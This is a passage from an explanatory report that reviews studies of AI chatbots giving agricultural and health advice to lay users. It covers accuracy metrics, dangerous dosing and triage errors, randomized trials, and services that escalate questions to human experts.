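| Spray imidacloprid 17.8 SL at 0.5 ml per litre | Missing | Contradicted (5 ml) |
| Aim at the base of the plants | Missing | Present |
| Spray in the cool hours | Present | Present |
| Wear gloves and a mask | Present | Present |
| Do not harvest for 14 days | Missing | Present |
| Store away from children and food | Present | Present |
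| **Recall** | 50% | 83% |
| **Precision** | 100% | 83% |
| **F1** | 67% | 83% |

The reply with ten times the right dose scores clearly higher on F1 because it contains more correct advice. But a farmer who followed it would mix a much stronger poison than intended, which could damage the crop and the environment, according to the paper. F1 counts every fact equally, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong time of day. The contradiction check is meant to catch such errors, and its results need to be read separately from the accuracy score.

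The vague reply won't cause an overdose by itself, but it hardly helps. The farmer still has to choose a product and a dose, and will probably ask the shop that sells it. Many pesticide dealers give poor advice or none, so a chatbot that withholds the dose may only be moving the risk to them. Singh and colleagues argue that leaving out a dose or a precaution is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation. That seems right for a precaution. It is much less convincing for a dose, because a farmer given a wrong dose may simply spray instead of looking elsewhere for one, which they would have to do if the chatbot gave none.

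### What fine-tuning changed

The paper compares ten standard models with fine-tuned versions of three of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on 12,000 expert answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
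| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, is the most extreme example of a model whose answers were safe but useless. Nearly everything in them matched a golden fact, but they left out 87% of what the experts thought a farmer should hear. Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini on expert answers almost doubled its recall but lowered its precision by 11 percentage points. True statements that the experts did not include also count against precision, so a precision of 53% does not mean that 47% of the claims were false. Even the best model missed about four in ten of the golden facts.

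More training data did not always help. When the team mixed the expert answers with machine-generated ones to make 62,000 examples, the F1 of GPT-4o Mini fell to 33.0%, below its score with no fine-tuning. It recovered to 52.7% with 130,000 examples. Results also varied by subject, from 61.1% for irrigation to 22.7% for when to harvest vegetables, although some subjects had only a few questions.

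Four agronomists also compared answers to 308 questions without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini in 65.9% of cases. They had to choose an answer even when they saw no difference, which could have exaggerated the margin.

The paper defines specificity but doesn't give each model's score for it. A statement counts as specific if a farmer can act on it and it has at least two of six features: a named crop or product, a place, a time, a quantity, a condition or comparison, and a reason. Recall is a rough substitute, since "apply urea after transplanting" does not match a golden fact that gives the amount and the day. By that measure, fine-tuning made the answers much more specific. But answers score higher on the paper's separate measure of conversational quality if they name general types of chemical rather than brands, which could make them vaguer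 again.

There is less evidence on dangerous errors. Among 200 pesticide questions, contradictions fell from 3.2% with the standard models to 1.4% with fine-tuning and stitching, or from about six to about three. A difference that small could easily be chance, since three cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 0.3% and 4.3%. Doses more than twice the recommended amount were rarer, with at most two in any group. But if a tenth of Farmer.Chat's 8 million answers had been about pesticides (an invented share), a rate of 1.4% would mean about 11,000 contradictions.

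The check may also miss the kind of error that probably destroyed the sesame crop in Anhui, because its rules don't count a different method for the same goal as a contradiction. If the experts recommend one weedkiller for sesame and the model recommends fomesafen, the software could treat fomesafen as an alternative unless the golden facts include a warning against it. The answer would then lose some precision but not be flagged as a contradiction. Checking answers against the official list of crops approved for each product would be a better way to catch this error.

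### Chemical advice in Bengali

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) is a larger test for Bangladesh, with 85,979 questions and answers in Bengali drawn from 284 official publications. Of the questions, 11,224 ask about treatments such as fertiliser, pesticides and weedkillers, and two-thirds of their answers name at least one chemical. The dataset links each chemical to its source text, so software can check the chemical and dose a model recommends against the original.

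They tested models on 346 of the treatment questions, once with the question alone and once with the passage containing the answer added. The second test is the best case for retrieval-augmented generation because the search has already succeeded. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the source's chemical, dose and unit exactly, and as a hallucination if it gave chemical advice that the source did not support. Most of the remaining answers left out the treatment.

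| Model | Correct, question only | Hallucinated, question only | Correct, with source | Hallucinated, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.6% | 15.9% | 51.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.7% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 9.5% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 5.5% |

These results also show a tension between safe and useful answers. When given only the question, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated least, mainly because it seldom recommended a treatment. When also given the source, it answered more often and was right more often, but its hallucinations tripled. No model's hallucination rate fell below 4%, even when it was given the correct passage, so a good library reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them.

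These rates do not measure harm. In one example, a farmer asks what to spray on rice with blast, a fungal disease. The source recommends mancozeb at 2 g per litre, and the model suggests carbendazim at 5 g. Carbendazim is a real fungicide, and the verdict means only that the source did not recommend it. The "correct" figures are also strict, since an answer can fail for giving the active ingredient instead of the product name.

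KrishokChat also includes 323 questions that a model shouldn't answer straight away, such as a request for an insecticide when nobody has identified the pest. Of these, 51 called for a refusal and 272 for a clarifying question. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved as intended in only 24% of cases. A small version of Gemma 4 that the researchers had fine-tuned on their own data did so only once. They suspect that training only on questions with answers taught it to always answer. They didn't test the model before fine-tuning it, so it may have been poor at this already. Digital Green also trains its models on answered questions, so a similar test of Farmer.Chat would be well worth running.

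### How current the results are

Researchers have been testing general models on farm advice since at least 2023, when Tzachor, Devare and colleagues tested GPT's technical advice for Nigerian cassava farmers. They reported enough shortcomings to propose involving human experts throughout the design of such systems. That study is now mainly of historical interest, and the later ones are becoming dated too. Most of the models in Digital Green's 2026 paper date from 2024. The newest in KrishokChat include Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The strongest models would probably score higher, perhaps by a lot.

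Farmers don't necessarily get the strongest model, though. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini for the live service, which had over a million users by February. In Digital Green's tests, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 at 15% of the cost, a large saving for a charity that answers millions of questions. For the service's users, a test of this older, smaller model may be a better guide than a test of the latest one.

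### Yields, income and poisonings

All these scores rate only the chatbot's answers. The results of following those answers matter more to a farmer, and the evidence on results comes mostly from surveys. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) reports phone interviews with 450 Kenyan users. Seven in ten had applied some of the advice in the previous 30 days, 96% thought their farming had improved, and 78% described their season as "much better".

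Besides asking for opinions, the survey's interviewers asked farmers what they had done. They could see each farmer's recent questions but not the chatbot's replies. Analysts later compared the farmers' answers with the logged advice and found full or partial overlap in 49% of cases. So the chatbot does influence what people do, but about half of the reported actions did not match its advice, which makes it hard to credit or blame the chatbot for the harvest.

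The survey had no comparison group and measured no yields, and a good season could reflect good rain. Half of the respondents had a university-level education, so they were probably better than most smallholders at spotting a strange answer. One said he could confirm a recommendation with the local farm-supply shop before applying it. But the advice also reaches people who never see the app. In the month before the interview, 79% of users had shared the advice, and over a third of those had shared it with more than ten people.

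Collis and colleagues report a similar survey of over 800 farmers across the five services. Satisfaction was high, but 33% did not find all the information easy to understand, and less educated farmers had more trouble. Half of those who had not applied the advice said they could not get or afford the supplies. In Ghana, most of the 36 farmers surveyed for *Pezego-HITL* (2026) estimated that a chatbot with human checks had saved most of their yields, but again nobody measured the crop.

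The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI, 2025) announced its own user tests of the service in November 2025. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* gives early observations from India and Kenya, but the official results are still to come. Women benefited from a simpler introduction to the app and help from other users, and spoken answers mattered most to farmers with less schooling. Farmers trusted the advice more when it agreed with their experience and with what advisers had told them before. The patients in Bangalore who preferred antibiotics for a cold judged advice in much the same way. In the Kenyan survey, women trusted the service more than men did, but only 58% of women found all of its information easy to understand, compared with 66% of men.

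At least one study has measured yield. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes a farm management contest in which researchers managed a plot using ChatGPT-4o's decisions. The plot's yield was above average, and it finished in the top third of entrants. This is encouraging, but it was one plot. The researchers also supplied detailed data on its soil, weather and past performance, far more than a smallholder supplies in a voice message about yellow leaves.

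Randomised trials, which compare similar villages with and without a service, should provide better evidence. Two are under way for Farmer.Chat, but neither has published results. Such trials are feasible at a large scale. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised the rollout of an earlier kind of digital advice among 13,675 rice farmers in India.

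- **Kenya.** Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County. Half of the villages get the app. Its main outcomes are use of advice, knowledge, farming practices and decision-making, with productivity and income as secondary ones. It runs until March 2027.
- **Ethiopia.** *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) covers 317 villages and about 2,600 households until January 2028. Productivity is a main outcome. The trial can reliably detect a change in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more, so it could miss a smaller but still valuable gain, or a smaller loss.

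A third trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, will measure yields and profit margins in 240 maize villages in Nigeria. But every farmer in the trial can use the AI tool, so it seems designed to compare ways of communicating risk rather than to test whether having a chatbot helps.

None of these studies has measured poisonings, and none of the trials includes them among its outcomes. The trials would also be too small to reveal much about them. The Kenyan trial is meant to include about 3,000 households, half of them with the app. If bad advice poisoned somebody in one of every thousand households using the app, researchers would expect one or two cases, too few to distinguish from the pesticide accidents that happen anyway. An average can also hide serious losses. If 99 farmers each gain 5% and one loses the whole crop, the average still rises by about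 4%.

Digital Green could look for harm more directly by following up on bad answers. It keeps logs of conversations, and the Kenyan survey matched logs to phone interviews. It could run its contradiction check on every pesticide answer and phone the farmers who received a wrong dose, to ask whether they noticed, whether they sprayed and what happened next. If the check ran every day, some of those calls would come early enough to stop the spraying.

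## Trials of health chatbots with lay users

None of Digital Green's published tests or surveys shows whether people decide better with a chatbot than without one. Health researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not. The best-known trial, from the University of Oxford, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

### The Oxford trial

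The Oxford team recruited 1,298 people online, chosen to match the UK's adult population. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team gave them detailed scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

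Some participants used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and most of the control group used a search engine.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition about 95% of the time and recommended the right action about 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition in under 35% of cases and chose the right action in about 44%. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that these users did no better than the control group on either measure. Adam Mahdi, who led the research group, told Science News that people who used search tools did significantly better at identifying the condition, at over 40%.

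The trial's most quoted result is the fall in correct diagnoses from 95% to 35%, but the choice of action matters more to someone deciding whether to travel to a clinic. A patient who goes to hospital without knowing what is wrong can still get a diagnosis there. The models alone chose the right action only about 12 percentage points more often than people using them did. They still got it wrong in more than four cases out of ten, so a user who passed on every detail would often have received bad advice. Mahdi thinks chatbots have the medical knowledge and people struggle to get it out of them, which fits the results on diagnosis much better than the results on what to do.

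The participants were not ill and worked from a doctor's description, which listed symptoms a real patient might never think to mention. But a real patient can feel whether a headache came on suddenly, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more. The participants were also adults in Britain who were comfortable online, so the results may not carry over to people who read with difficulty or live hours from a doctor.

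The comparison with the control group matters for causation in a negligence claim because it suggests that the average person without a chatbot also makes many wrong choices. But a court decides one person's case, and a chat log showing that the chatbot told the patient to stay at home would be much stronger evidence than any chatbot trial.

### Where the information was lost

The conversations went wrong from the start because participants often did not know what to tell the chatbot. Mahdi says that people tend to give information gradually rather than all at once. Someone who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters when they have a headache has no reason to mention it.

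Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants worked from a scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate medical help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and advised resting in a dark, quiet room.

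Mahdi says that nobody knows why the answers differed so much. The reason may be that only one of the two participants mentioned that the headache was sudden. A headache that reaches full strength within moments is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, and a doctor would have asked the other participant how quickly theirs came on.

Even when a chatbot had enough information, its answers often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians found clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whereas ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, these results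 are only suggestive, but they fit the earlier finding that lay readers trusted poor medical answers about as much as doctors' answers.

Moderate losses at each stage can add up to the large gap in the trial. Suppose that users pass on the decisive symptoms 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users pick it out of the answer 55% of the time. These are made-up rates, but together they give

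0.70 × 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 37%,

close to the result for people using chatbots. If the chatbot then asked about every missing symptom, the total would rise only to about 52%, because users would still have to choose the right suggestion. A better medical model could add very little, since its own step is already at 95%.

### Chatbots that ask and users who learn

Doctors ask questions to find out about symptoms that patients haven't mentioned. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the same with people who had real symptoms. The researchers work at Google, and their chatbot ran on the company's Gemini model. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people in the United States completed a conversation with it through the app for Fitbit fitness trackers.

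The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot. The basic version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. Two went through the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptom started, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two chose their own questions. Participants could later report their own doctor's diagnosis, and the researchers counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions.

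All four chatbot versions that asked questions were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot also beat doctors who read the same transcripts, although those doctors could not ask questions.

This trial is the best evidence so far that a change in design can recover information that users leave out. Breda and colleagues say that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. But only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and they all owned a fitness tracker and had managed to see a doctor. The trial also scored the chatbot's list of five possible illnesses, not what users did with it. A list that long could make it harder to pick the right illness, which was the other problem in the Oxford study.

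Another approach is to teach the user. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Everyone consulted the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini. Half first got video lessons, each 30 seconds or less, on matters such as how to start and end a consultation. Raters judged from the transcripts how well each person understood their own health needs. The group with the lessons averaged 2.95 and the other group 2.34.

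People aged 40 or over gained twice as much from the lessons as younger people. Rural participants, who usually have fewer doctors nearby, gained less than urban ones (0.53 points against 0.73). In an earlier pilot in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four out of ten consultations reached the end, and engineers had to adapt the service to weak networks.

Everyone in this trial had the chatbot, so the results cannot show whether having it was better than having nothing. The researchers did not include a group with ordinary care, partly because there were too few doctors to provide it. A score based on transcripts also favours people who have just learned how to talk to the chatbot, whether or not they later look after themselves any better. Li and colleagues report that all of the chatbot's replies were safe and free of hallucinations. No other study described here reports results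 close to that, so the check may have been lenient.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage means rating a problem as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. People often bring triage decisions to chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

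OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York had tested its triage. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians used professional guidelines to agree how urgent each one was. The researchers ran every scenario in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race, whether somebody played down the symptoms and whether the patient had insurance, which produced 960 answers.

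ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, typically by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. *CARE-Bench* notes that it also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home. In one asthma scenario, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. Its suicide helpline alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

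*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* adds that the advice was more accurate when the scenario included vital signs or laboratory results. Few people have these at home, and patients who live far from a clinic are especially unlikely to have them.

The 52% is based on only four of the 60 scenarios. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* and found that emergency care was the only acceptable answer in just those four. Two described asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 variants, so ChatGPT Health gave 64 answers, of which 33 were not urgent enough. Those 33 included 28 of the 32 asthma answers but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis answers. A doctor who reviewed the cases for the paper did not agree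 that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

The format of the test also affected the results. It required one letter from A to D and told the chatbot to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the original scenarios to six other models in several formats. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50%. When they used the same rewritten messages but asked for a single letter, it was 21%.

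The prose answers were less alarming than the 50% figure suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, see someone the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so this advice counted as under-triage.

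This criticism makes 52% unreliable as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it, and it does not affect the finding about suicide alerts. Same-day advice is also riskier for patients who live far from a hospital. Someone ten minutes away can wait and go if the symptoms get worse, but someone with a four-hour journey may need to leave immediately.

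According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but argued that it did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT Health, which is designed for conversations with follow-up questions. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of users had access and that the company was still improving the tool's safety. OpenAI also says the tool "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That does little to answer the criticism, because people decide whether to go to hospital before they are diagnosed or treated.

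OpenAI is right that a single message is an artificial test. However, the Oxford participants had conversations and still did much worse than models that received all the information at once. Google's trial suggests that follow-up questions help if the chatbot is built to ask them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a good way to settle the matter, which is to write the patient's answers in advance, let the chatbot ask any questions, and score only its final advice.

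More recent models seem to catch most emergencies when they have all the facts. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric scenarios. All but one of the models were released between March 2025 and March 2026. They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, although the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 16%. In all 23, they advised care within 24 to 48 hours. About 97% of all their mistakes overstated the urgency.

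The models also rated their confidence as high for all 23 missed emergencies and for almost every other answer, so the ratings would not have helped a user spot the errors. The messages were unusually complete, with a median length of 564 words. Few people in a crisis write that much, and those who write less may leave out the detail that makes the case an emergency.

Too much caution is better than too little, but it still does harm. A labourer who travels to hospital for a condition that would have cleared up at home loses a day's pay and the fare, and may ignore the next warning.

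### Doctors' and health experts' ratings

Triage tests check one decision against an answer key. Ratings by doctors can catch more kinds of mistakes, including dangerous advice that nobody thought to put in the key. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots the same 222 questions about adults, children, pregnancy and breastfeeding, all of a kind that people commonly type into search engines. Physicians judged all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

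| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | Between Claude and Llama |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

An answer was "problematic" if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write, and "unsafe" if acting on it could harm the patient. Several answers recommended giving water to babies, which can kill a young infant. One suggested using tweezers to get modelling clay out of a child's ear. Another said a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast.

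The most common fault was failing to ask for information the answer depended on. All four chatbots gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, for example, because the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. The Oxford participants left out symptoms, and the questions in this study left out almost everything. In both cases, the chatbots mostly answered without asking for more detail.

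Draelos and colleagues collected the answers in late 2024, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. Only one physician judged each answer, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison. The physicians also identified only potential harms; a parent who reads about tweezers, for example, may well decide not to use them.

Almost all of this research is in English. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, studied a chatbot that 9,035 people used at workshops in Nepal between October 2023 and February 2024. About a fifth of the users were female community health volunteers. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 in two versions, with and without access to a library of health booklets. Four reproductive health experts rated its answers to about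 14,000 questions.

The experts judged 62.1% of the answers accurate but only 35.1% "proper", meaning accurate, complete, in the right language and free of other major faults. The main fault was missing information, in 74% of answers. Much of this probably had nothing to do with Nepali, because the researchers' length limit cut off 65% of answers mid-sentence. The experts rated under 1% of answers unsafe, compared with 5% to 13% in the American review, but the Nepali rating scheme defined safety mainly as responding properly to violence, abuse and mental health crises.

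The study had no English-language group, so its overall scores do not show how much worse the chatbot was in Nepali. It provides better evidence about scripts. Many users typed Nepali in the Latin alphabet, as people often do on phones. When Sharma and colleagues put 100 of the questions to the newer GPT-4, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 26% for GPT-3.5 on the same questions. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were Latin-letter replies to Latin-letter questions. It did better when it replied to such questions in Devanagari, the standard script for Nepali. Both models are now well out of date, but the result suggests that a service should test the spelling and script its users type, as well as the language.

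### Real conversations in four countries

Studies of what people actually ask health chatbots are rarer. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that most research on health information either rates chatbots' answers or relies on users' self-reports.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their entire ChatGPT history, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7. Most conversations scored well, but between 20.6% and 26.3%, depending on the country, contained a reply that scored 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk. For questions about symptoms or an existing illness, the share was between 33% and 48%.

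The researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations. ChatGPT gave wrong or harmful advice in 61 of them, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. It advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease.

These people had real concerns, and many live where doctors are scarce, so they resemble users who cannot check an answer more than the participants in the other studies do. But they were online crowdworkers who use ChatGPT a lot, and probably few were farmers or people with little schooling. The scores also come from a model, not a doctor. One of the researchers found a concrete fault in every flagged conversation they read, but someone looking for a fault in a conversation already marked as risky is likely to find one.

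In all four countries, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise may have causes other than worse advice. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to fail, and newer models may keep people talking longer. Newer models may also answer questions that older ones refused. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better scores on medical tests make real conversations safer.

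Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then scored 5,657 of the conversations again, giving the AI judge information the user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. The largest change was in fitness advice, where a plan that suits a healthy adult may be dangerous for someone who has mentioned recent surgery. Giving the judge a list of a person's illnesses may make it stricter in general, and ChatGPT does not always have access to earlier chats, so the true share could be lower.

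The finding could still matter in court. A company can reasonably say that it had no way of knowing about an illness the user never mentioned, but that defense would be much harder to make for a chatbot that remembers the user's operation and recommends heavy lifting anyway.

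## Health services that keep a human behind the chatbot

The lay users in those studies used the chatbot on their own. Some health services in India and Kenya put a trained person behind the AI, or between the AI and the patient. Three have published enough detail to compare. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in Rajasthan, India, and PROMPTS answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya by text message. AI Consult checks the notes of clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi.

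| | ASHABot | PROMPTS | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the AI's output | The health worker | The mother | The clinician, not the patient |
| What triggers escalation | The library has no answer | The message looks urgent or complex | The AI finds a serious problem in the notes |
| How long the human takes | 59 hours on average for an agreed answer | 1 minute or up to 15 for urgent messages (accounts differ) | The clinician sees the alert during the visit |
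| If nobody responds | The health worker looks elsewhere | An automated reply covers the night | The visit goes on with the problem unresolved |

### Questions the library cannot answer

India has nearly a million community health workers, called ASHAs, who start with three or four weeks of training. Their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives, have 18 months of it. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives used for 107 days.

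1. An ASHA asks a question in Hindi, by text or voice.
2. The system searches a library that doctors have compiled from government guidelines and training manuals. If it finds the answer, GPT-4 writes a reply and sends it straight to her.
3. If it finds nothing, it tells her "I don't know" and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives.
4. Once three of them agree, it sends her their answer. If they are split, it asks more of them.

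The ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the chatbot could not answer 264 of them. It sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, about four a day each, and they accepted roughly a fifth. Each question needed three replies to produce an agreed answer but got 2.3 on average, so only 19 of the 264 received one. By the time an agreed answer arrived, the ASHA had usually found the answer elsewhere. Individual replies took 31 hours on average, so dropping the three-person rule would have produced more answers, but they would still have been slow.

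Nurse-midwives had good reasons not to reply. They got nothing for the extra work, and some feared leaving a record of what they did not know. One skipped a question about how long a pregnant woman can safely walk because the answer depends on the pregnancy, the system gave her no way to ask about it, and she worried that a wrong answer would add to the risk. A service that wants nurse-midwives to reply probably has to pay for their time and make clear who is responsible for an honest mistake.

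ASHAs who got no answer to an urgent question turned to handbooks, supervisors or doctors. One who had accidentally given infants too much iron syrup asked a senior health worker, who reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. When the question was less urgent, ASHAs tried the chatbot again later or gave up.

A more serious weakness is that the chatbot forwards a question only when its library has no answer, however dangerous the question is. One ASHA gave two babies each other's vaccines and asked the chatbot what to do. It told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she stopped worrying. That advice may have been fine, but a supervisor should hear about a vaccine mix-up. The chatbot had an answer, so it did not forward the question, and supervisors could not see the ASHAs' conversations.

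Wrong answers also go straight to the ASHA, without a nurse-midwife seeing them. In a pilot with 374 questions, the chatbot answered 299, and field workers marked nine of the answers inaccurate. Three of those errors came from discrepancies in the government documents, such as inconsistent doses.

### Danger signs by text message

PROMPTS, a service run by the Kenyan charity Jacaranda Health, escalates messages by urgency. Women enrol for free, mostly at public clinics, and can text a question from any phone. Software labels each message by topic and priority, answers the routine ones automatically and passes the rest to a helpdesk.

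*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) puts the automated share at about 86% and describes a helpdesk that is staffed day and night and answers high-priority messages within a minute. Jacaranda Health's *2 million mothers* gives a response time of under 15 minutes, while its *Faith's Story* reports that human agents handle urgent messages by day and automated replies take over at night. The service has grown quickly, so each account may have been right at some point, but a woman who starts bleeding at night needs to know which one is current.

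The software also has to recognise that her message is urgent. In *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, Hamilton quotes Jacaranda's technology director as saying that it classifies type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy. That figure does not measure how many emergencies the software misses. If one message in a hundred were an emergency, software that labelled every message routine would be 99% accurate on urgency.

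A service can make these decisions easier to check by leaving less of the work to the AI. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system from Noora Health, a non-profit that supports training for families in Indian district hospitals. At first, a language model alone classified messages as emergencies or not, using a list of danger signs. Any change to its instructions could make its performance worse. In the newer version, the model only identifies the symptoms, and fixed rules determine whether they indicate an emergency. Clinicians have added 48 rules so far without having to change the model's instructions.

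Vatsa and colleagues tested PROMPTS in a trial with 6,139 women at 40 Kenyan health facilities, half of which invited women to enrol. PROMPTS had small benefits for knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care. At the facilities that invited women to enrol, 48% of women had the recommended number of check-ups after birth, compared with 41% at the other facilities. PROMPTS had no significant effect on the combined measure of seeking care for danger signs, although more women sought care for their own danger signs after birth (16% against 14%).

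That is disappointing, because danger signs are among the service's priorities. However, the trial tested the whole package of reminders, information and helpdesk, and judging by Jacaranda's records, a quarter of enrolled women never actively use it. The trial also ran in 2021 and 2022, and MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* describes a newer system, built on Google's Gemma models, that handles over 15,000 questions a day.

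### What it costs to escalate more

Any service like this has to decide how worrying a message must look before a human sees it. Suppose 10,000 questions arrive each day and one worker can handle 60. The number of workers needed is

questions × share escalated ÷ questions per worker.

If the service escalates 5% of questions, it needs 9 workers on duty each day (500 ÷ 60, rounded up). If it lowers its threshold and escalates 15%, it needs 25. To cover seven days with staff who each work five, it would need to employ about 13 people in the first case and 35 in the second.

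Now suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of the 10,000 messages are real emergencies, and that the high bar catches 85 of them and the low bar 95. The low bar sends the helpdesk 1,000 more messages a day, of which 10 are emergencies. The manager sees 22 more salaries and staff who complain about pointless questions. Under the high bar, those 10 women get only an automated reply, and the service may never learn what happened to them. Managers may therefore set the bar by the number of nurses they can afford, which is likely to make it too high. Catching 10 more emergencies a day seems well worth 22 salaries, provided that a nurse's reply changes what the women do.

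Lowering the threshold without hiring anyone would not work either. Nine workers can answer 540 messages a day, so 960 of the 1,500 would be waiting at the end of the first day. Sorting the queue by urgency would get the obvious emergencies answered first, but the less obvious ones, which the lower threshold was supposed to catch, would be near the back.

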